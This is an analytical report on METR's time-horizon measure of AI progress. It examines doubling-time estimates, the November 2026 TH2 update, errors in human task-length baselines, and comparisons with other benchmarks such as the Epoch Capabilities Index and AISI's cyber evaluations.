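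On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Its page also listed three recent models without a published horizon, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR's next suite came out in late November. For the half year in between, the best-known measure of AI progress was unreliable for frontier models, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months the horizon of the best models would have more than tripled. A law that ties a duty to a measured horizon would have to allow for such gaps, which are most likely when models are improving fastest.

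Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace was to judge, even from inside METR. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, that seemed far too low, and Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November result was about 40 hours, at the top of the January range and well below the March guess.

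### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2, a suite meant to raise that ceiling with much longer tasks. Models do worse than people on its open-ended tasks, which call for judgement.

Timing people on very long tasks takes a lot of labor. Having three professionals each spend 200 hours on one task would take 600 hours, about a quarter of all the human working time behind the original suite. METR therefore relies mostly on estimates of how long people would need, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. As a result, the long end of the scale, where the newest models are, has the least direct measurement.

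Errors in the estimated task lengths would affect the doubling time as well as the horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour on TH1.1, and 21 months after its release the best models were at about 40 hours. That is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true lengths, the best models' horizon would be about 20 hours and the doubling time would be 4.9 months. For the doubling time to be the original seven months, the estimates would have to be five times the true lengths, which would put the horizon at eight hours.

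The newest models in the update include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that it can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

Press reports made this look like a small change. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to what TH1.1 gave for models from 2023 onwards. The pace is now nearly double that of the March 2025 result, but it may not have changed since the January 2026 results, because the new interval includes both the 131 days measured from 2023 and the 89 days measured from 2024. The update is therefore good evidence that the faster pace of recent years has lasted, but weak evidence of any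 further acceleration.

A simple extrapolation of the new trend reaches 200-hour tasks at the end of July 2027. If a working week is 40 hours, 200 hours is five times as long, which takes log₂(5), or about 2.32, doublings. At 3.6 months each, they take 8.4 months, counting from 20 November 2026.

The date is less certain than it looks:

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Date at which the horizon reaches 200 hours |
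|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.1 months | mid-April 2027 |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | end of July 2027 |
| 40 hours | 4.9 months | start of November 2027 |
| 30 hours | 3.6 months | mid-September 2027 |
| 60 hours | 3.6 months | late May 2027 |

The confidence interval for the doubling time is enough by itself to spread the dates over more than six months. Counting from a model's release instead of METR's update would make every date earlier by the time between the two. All of these dates are still well before late 2028, the earliest date Kwa and colleagues expected for the shorter, 167-hour horizon.

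Cotra doubts that human hours remain a good unit for such long tasks. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide among several people, and most projects that take years are collections of shorter ones. Cotra thinks a model that could consistently do 80-hour tasks may therefore be able to make progress on a surprising number of larger software projects by dividing them up and keeping good records, though probably not on all of them, since dividing a project well is itself a long task. A regulator who set a threshold at 1,000 hours could then find that models were already doing 1,000-hour projects while their measured horizon was far below it. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested rating a task by the calendar time a large team would need.

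### How the starting year moves the answer

The starting year has affected the estimated doubling time more than the change of task suite has. On TH1.1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the estimate from 196 days to 89, even though both periods end with the same models.

The main reason is a slow stretch between the first GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-4o, in May 2024. On the TH1.1 tasks their horizons were 3.5 and about 5 minutes, so the horizon grew by only half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 5 minutes to 320. That is six doublings, one every three months. Anyone who starts the line at GPT-4 includes the slow stretch and gets an average of about five months between those two endpoints, while anyone who starts at GPT-4o leaves it out. (METR's own figures are somewhat different because it fits a line through all the frontier models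 in the period.)

People using the first suite had already encountered this. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's fit to the same suite from 2024 onwards gave 109 days, shorter than either yearly figure. New models had come out in the meantime, and a trend fitted over two years can differ from the trend within each year. Because so few frontier models come out each year, one strong release can change the estimated doubling time by weeks.

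The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* concluded from TH1.1 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months also works out to tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of that slowdown by November 2026.

METR's results from January can be tested against what came next. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. Extending each of the three trends from there gives a prediction for November 2026:

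| Start of the TH1.1 trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The measured horizon was about 40 hours, so the trend from 2023 came closest. The trend from 2019 was too low by a factor of two, and the trend from 2024 was too high by slightly more. One comparison between two suites cannot settle which starting year is best, especially since Opus 4.5's confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. But it is evidence against choosing the steepest stretch just because it is the most recent. Progress over part of that stretch may also have been unusually easy, because it includes horizons below 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI.

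The choice of trend makes a difference of eight months for a target as near as 200 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the fastest of the three trends reaches 200 hours in June 2027 and the slowest in February 2028. The gap is much wider for a working year of about 2,000 hours, which the fastest trend reaches in about 16 months and the slowest in three years. A law that took two years to come into force would be eight months late if the fastest trend held and a year early if the slowest did.

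## Do other measures of AI ability show similar growth?

METR's doubling time depends partly on which software tasks METR picks, so results from other tasks and from measures other than task length are a useful check. Most of these results also show fast growth, but the pace varies widely.

### Time horizons in other fields

The broadest comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), covers nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated how long each benchmark's questions take people, then looked for the time horizon that would produce each model's published score. Some benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own task suite, a β of about 0.6. When tested on that suite, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the original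 ones.

The median doubling time was about four months, and the range was roughly 2.5 to 17 months.

| Kind of task | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own suite | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
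| Driving | Records of Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | 17 to 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Models were about two years behind at operating computers, but were improving at a similar rate. This fits the 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. Driving was the clear exception. METR counted an hour without the driver having to take over as success at a one-hour task, and on that measure Tesla's software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year. METR thinks the robotaxi company Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data.

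For some tasks, length hardly predicts difficulty, so a time horizon is not very informative. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, because the question stays the same length. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, where the amount a client paid had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

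Many of the human times behind these results are rough estimates. For MATH, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions, and for LiveCodeBench he used his own typical times from preparing for job interviews. The choice of benchmarks may also make AI look more capable than it is, since people tend to build tests for skills that models are about to acquire. The benchmarks mostly leave out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

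### Hacking

Cybersecurity matters more to lawmakers than maths contests do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured horizons on cybersecurity tasks, including reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and breaking into websites. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend implied, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

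The November estimate of an eight-month doubling time implies nearly threefold growth in a year, while the February estimate of 4.7 months implies nearly sixfold. An official who planned around the November estimate would have badly underestimated growth within months. The February estimate was more robust in one respect, because leaving out any single model only moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024.

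AISI's suite also ran out of hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, partly because models with no limit succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It has therefore turned to cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, one of them in six out of ten attempts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI has built.

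These results show that hacking ability is growing quickly, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. The two earlier ranges were small networks without active defences, and the model already had access when it started.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test reads a problem, decides what to try and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same one each time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researchers hired 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each task.

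The main score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a certain result divided by the computing time the model needs, so a model that needs 10 hours where the expert needed 20 scores 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Between 2023 and December 2025 the frontier score doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The fast period is less than a year long, so it contains only about three doublings.

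The same runs show a much slower trend when judged only by the quality of the final results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this score, which ignores how much computing the results took, doubled every 14.6 months with no significant acceleration. Diminishing returns probably explain much of the difference. Late in a project, an expert may spend many hours on a tiny improvement, so a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's result with far less computing.

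Models have mostly improved at combining and adjusting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. They also hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, which made those tasks more like real research. The scores of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

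### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models get close to the maximum score on a single benchmark too soon for it to show a long trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. Harder tests replace the old ones, but nobody can directly compare 45% on a new test with 90% on an old one.

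Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), of which Anthropic has an internal version. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the public index combines 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken more than one of them as links. If the same models do worse on test B than on test A, then B is harder, and a new model that has taken only B can still be compared with an old one that took only A. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

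p = σ(α(C − D))

- p is the model's expected score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1.
- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function that METR also uses.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from benchmark scores alone. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, which came out almost 14 months apart.

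One point adds more to the score on some tests than on others. For a model that scores about 50%, the formula gives a gain of roughly α/4 per point. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, α is 0.21 and one point adds about 5 percentage points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, α is 0.08 and one point adds 2 percentage points.

Epoch AI first estimated that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its newer analysis separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, from other models. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have raised the top score by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Later scores fit that pace. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, which is 12.5 points above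 GPT-5, released ten months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked four measures for a speed-up. The ECI, METR's horizons and an index of maths tests all sped up, but an index based on WeirdML did not. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models much for these conditions. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily miss a change of pace.

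### Why a straight line can also be exponential

The ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024, while METR's horizon has doubled every few months. Both can be true of the same progress, as their formulas show. In METR's formula a model's ability appears as log₂ h, the logarithm of its horizon. In Epoch AI's it appears as C. If the two track the same underlying ability, then

log₂ h = a + C/k

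where a is a constant and k is the number of index points that go with one doubling of the horizon. If C rises by g points a year, the horizon doubles every k/g years. Steady growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in the horizon.

Models with scores on both scales give a rough value for k. On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon is 5.9 doublings above that of the first GPT-4. Its ECI is 24 points higher (150 against 126), so each doubling corresponds to about four points. If ECI rises by 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.4 months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, while a rise of 6 points a year would mean a doubling every eight months.

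The conversion from ECI to time horizon is imprecise, however. Claude Opus 4.5 has the same ECI as GPT-5, but its horizon is 50% longer. Naam (2026) also objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons calculated from the ECI are far longer than those OpenAI and Google find in their own work.

Whether AI progress is "exponential" depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. Doubling is more meaningful for task length in hours, which has a true zero, so a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one.

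The choice of scale changes how far away a threshold looks, but not when a model crosses it or when lawmakers have to start. Suppose a law takes two years and the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year. When work on the law has to begin, the best model is 28 points short of the threshold, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Measured by its horizon, the same model is seven doublings short, at less than 1% of the threshold. The claim that danger looks remote until very late therefore assumes that people judge AI by something that grows like the horizon. If their impressions follow something closer to the index, they would see the threshold approach at a steady pace.

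### How independent the measures are

The measures overlap a good deal. They mostly test models from the same few companies, so one strong release such as Mythos Preview can lift several trends at once. METR took the scores for at least three of its benchmarks from Epoch AI. Google DeepMind funded and helped write *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI. The index ranks Google DeepMind's own models, although Epoch AI has full rights over it.

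A more serious problem is that companies train their models hardest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller on other tasks. METR's November 2026 update included one such task, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

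Still, the methods differ enough to rule out some errors. The ECI doesn't use human completion times, so mistakes in METR's human baselines cannot explain why ECI growth sped up in 2024. AISI used its own tasks and timed its own experts, and still got a doubling time close to METR's. TasteVal scores also don't simply follow from ECI scores. Jaffe and Sherburn found that TasteVal's main score doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before December 2025 and with every 4.6 points afterwards.

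The evidence for fast growth is therefore strong where a computer can check the result, and much weaker elsewhere. The measure least like the others, which tracks Tesla's driving software, also showed the slowest improvement, though it covers only one company's product. Hacking is easy to check because an attack either works or fails, so the case for early rules can draw on direct measurements of hacking ability. None of these measures gives a doubling time for AI abilities relevant to biological weapons, the other danger Amodei expects soon.

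## How sound are the measurements behind the trend?

METR's critics mostly attack its figures for how long tasks take humans, which it uses to score the models. Errors in those figures can distort both a model's horizon and the doubling time, but they often distort only the horizon.

Suppose a task really takes a skilled person t minutes, and METR records it as c × t^γ minutes. The factor c stretches every task equally. The exponent γ makes the stretch grow with the length of the task if it is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1. A model with a true horizon h then gets a recorded horizon h′, where

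log₂ h′ = log₂ c + γ × log₂ h

If γ is exactly 1, every point on METR's chart moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope of the trend stays the same. Otherwise the slope changes too. If d is the true doubling time, the recorded one is

d′ = d/γ

If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks but double the true time for eight-hour tasks, γ would be about 1.11, and a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true doubling time of 4.0 months.

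In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR used a similar argument to defend its trend. The task lengths behind the original trend span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If errors in the recorded times had doubled the ratio between the longest and shortest tasks, the true span would be 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be only about 8% longer.

This works much less well for recent progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best models of November 2026, the horizon rose by only 5.3 doublings, so a single false doubling would be almost a fifth of the growth. The METR note includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time. If METR consistently misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The original seven-month doubling time is therefore much less vulnerable to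 this kind of error than the 3.6 months people now cite.

### Guessed times for the longest tasks

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1. Across the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates. The main reason for using estimates is the cost of timing people, on which METR had already spent more than $150,000 for its first paper.

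In March 2026 METR compared its guesses of task length with measured times, using tasks that had both. About 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were only slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three, but METR usually averages several attempts. If their errors are independent, the average of three attempts should be within a factor of about 1.8 in 80% of cases.

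Errors this large distort the top of the scale even if guesses are too low as often as too high. The suite has fewer tasks that take 30 hours than tasks that take 10, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated. The strongest models then get too much credit for solving it. To estimate the effect, METR added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no errors. This cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder test, which counted every task over eight hours as eight, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

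The correction made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it changes the doubling time as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6 came out a little over 11 months later. The horizon doubled every 3.2 months if Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or every 3.9 months if it reached 7 hours 38 minutes.

Some people also had a financial reason to overestimate how long tasks take. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor supplied and that nobody completed under timed conditions. METR based the task's length mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and it paid both of them more for a higher number. The contributor is sure that both were honest, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

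Even so, when the contributor removed every task with a guessed length and repeated METR's calculation, the trend hardly changed. This may be because the models of early 2025 failed most of those tasks. If a model has a one-hour horizon, failing a very long task affects its fitted curve about equally whether the task takes 10 hours or 20. The contributor warned that the guesses might matter more as models improved, and a year later Opus 4.6 could solve most of the long tasks at least some of the time.

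METR researchers who replied to the post said they were most confident that there was some kind of exponential trend. They were less sure of the precise doubling time, even less sure of the exact horizons, and least sure that any of these findings applied to real software work.

### Who the testers were and how METR paid them

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on human completion times is too poor to draw meaningful conclusions from the results. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. About 140 people made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks, which left roughly three successful timings per task in the first paper. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully.

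Witkin objects that people who earn by the hour have a reason to work slowly, and that only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. But on a task that took people four hours on average, that bonus was worth another four hours' pay. If hourly pay did slow people down, the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would change only if the slowdown was proportionally greater on long tasks than on short ones.

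METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This is strong evidence that the times are inflated, as Witkin argues, but the inflation is greatest for short tasks. Five minutes of reading doubles the length of a five-minute task and adds 1% to an eight-hour one. An error like this makes γ less than 1, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the one METR reports.

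Witkin's point about expertise is more damaging. Many testers worked outside their own speciality, and specialists might be barely faster at short tasks but much faster at long ones. When METR ran a small comparison on its own code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Suppose specialists could do what METR lists as a 40-hour task in eight hours. If their advantage grew steadily from nothing at one minute, the doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.5. If they had no advantage on tasks of up to an hour and gained all of it between one hour and 40 hours, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would return to seven months. METR's comparison covered too few problems to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

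Other weaknesses in the human times would mean that the true doubling time is shorter than estimated. The HCAST contributor points out that METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successful ones. A task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would then be recorded as about the same length as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours. ErnestScribbler, the blogger who reanalysed METR's data in November 2026, suggests that stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which would also make long tasks look too short. Testing this would require data that the blogger has requested but METR has not released.

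METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it was published, but it concedes much of the criticism about horizons. On its page of current measurements, METR says that the human times are probably too long. The January note adds that top engineers would be faster, and that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. METR thinks consistency mattered most. Consistency keeps the doubling time accurate if the testers are too slow by the same proportion on tasks of every length, but nobody has shown this.

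### How uncertain the horizons are

METR's confidence intervals have usually run from about half the estimated horizon to twice it, and they are wider for recent models. Adding more long tasks to the test suite narrows them. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1, which has more long tasks.

These intervals mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. Witkin objects that METR calculates the intervals as if the human times were exact, and expects the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included this uncertainty, the intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors on different tasks largely cancel out.

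Errors that push all the times in the same direction do not cancel. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or just over four months at METR's latest pace. A 10% error in the doubling time would take 12 doublings to shift a forecast by as much. If lawmakers are worried about a level of ability only two or three years away, a systematic error in the horizons could therefore mislead them more than a 10% error in the doubling time. They can avoid part of the problem by defining the threshold in METR's own hours, because an error that scaled all the human times equally would then affect the threshold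 and the models' horizons alike.

The choice of analysis matters most for the strongest model. METR's March analysis tried several alternatives on Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Assume it never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
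| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls if the model does better on short tasks. Because it occasionally fails very easy tasks, METR's formula fits a curve that declines gradually and so reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper.

Most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10% when METR left out the tasks it had published. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done so well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR sees the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

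Witkin applies a broader test that covers any task whose problem or solution is online. By that test, almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the first paper carry some risk. When the HCAST contributor left out all such tasks, the forecast date for month-long tasks moved back by half a year, or by two years if the trend started with GPT-4o. METR replied that this kind of filtering leaves too few tasks to say much.

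METR is right that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside its intervals, but for Opus 4.6 nearly all of them give lower estimates. The lowest figure in the table is almost at the bottom of the interval. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed at one hour, using that figure would make the doubling time 4.7 months instead of 3.2. That is still fast, but it would remove much of the apparent acceleration.

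### Is every doubling an equal step?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's formula with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p and t are the success rate and the human time, as in METR's formula, and the other terms are new:

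- α is the model's ability.
- β is a slope that all the models share.
- f converts human time into difficulty for AI.

METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to the data. They checked how well each version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The spline did better on all 12 of their measures, although the gain for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance.

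The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. The new method mostly changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves.

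Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's ability α by itself, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR fits one straight line to tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on how the models are ranked and spaced. METR's chart is therefore good evidence that ability on these tasks has grown steadily, but weaker evidence of how many minutes of work a model from the GPT-4 period could do.

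The flat stretch could matter more if there is another one among longer tasks. TH1.1 had no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same straight line. If 200-hour tasks were hardly any harder for models than 40-hour ones, a small improvement could take the horizon from 40 hours to 200. If difficulty rose steeply with length instead, the horizon could stall while models kept improving.

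### Do models fail at a constant rate?

The 50% horizon alone doesn't show how often a model succeeds at shorter or longer tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule for this. Suppose that for every minute a person would need, the model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. If that failure rate is λ, the probability of getting through a task of length t is

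p = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon h this equals one half, so λ = ln 2 / h, and

p = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, with h as the half-life. The success rate is 50% for a task of length h, 25% for one twice as long, and 12.5% for one three times as long.

The 80% horizon follows by setting p to 0.8:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × h

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, from which Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the rule predicts.

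This comparison is not decisive, because METR's 25-minute figure also comes from a fitted curve. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons. Doubling GPT-5's 80% horizon would give a ratio of 0.36, slightly above Ord's 0.32.

Hamilton (2026) provided better evidence by fitting a more general rule to METR's data:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's rule when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate because of these estimates.

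With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, close to GPT-5's measured 0.18. The rules differ most on long tasks:

| Time the task takes a person | Constant failure rate | Hamilton's rule, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 38% | 39% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 23% | 27% |
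| 40 hours | 0.0005% | 2% | 9% |

A falling failure rate could mean that a model that gets through the early steps is taking the right approach. But the rate would also fall if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty, because the model would fail the hard ones early and only the easy ones would be left. GPT-5's results fit this second explanation well, since it solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon every time and failed another third every time.

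METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but the two give very different estimates at very high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon can be a twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's.

The doubling time is much less affected, because Hamilton found that k had changed little as models improved. The 50% and 80% horizons then double at the same rate, whichever value of k is right.

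That holds only while the required success rate stays fixed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The new horizon is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's, the crossing point moves about 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which would explain the whole difference between the two doubling times. But a small error in the human curve also shifts it a lot, and that curve depends on the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its own task lengths.

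## Does a longer time horizon mean more real work done?

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only how well models do on tasks like METR's. But Witkin observes that people who share METR's chart usually imply, and sometimes say outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues were more careful, and began their paper by noting that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remains unclear.

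A METR task has a clear goal, a program checks whether the result is right, and a skilled newcomer can do it without knowing the project's history. At work, the request may be one line from a colleague who hasn't fully decided what to ask for, and many of the requirements are unwritten. For example, new code has to fit the way the rest is organised, and other people have to be able to maintain it. Sometimes it takes months to find out whether the work was good.

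### Untidy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this difference. They gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for every feature of untidy work it had, out of a list of 16. The features include a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, unstated requirements, and real-time coordination with others. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

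Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, but their success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the suite as on the other half. If that holds generally, messiness shortens the time horizon without changing its doubling time, and it weakens the argument for early rules only slightly. However, even METR's messiest tasks are tidier than an ordinary research project, so this evidence is limited.

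A LessWrong post, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, ran into the same limit. Its author looked for features that distinguish the tasks on which AI is unusually strong. Of the features chosen in advance, only one made a significant difference, and it was barely significant on one measure. That feature was whether a task needs only known approaches. The author still believes AI is much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects METR's tasks are too alike to show it.

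### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring can also miss faults that matter to the people who use the result. In a 2025 study of automatic and human scoring, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR then read the code that had passed and judged that none of it was ready to add to the project. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and messy code.

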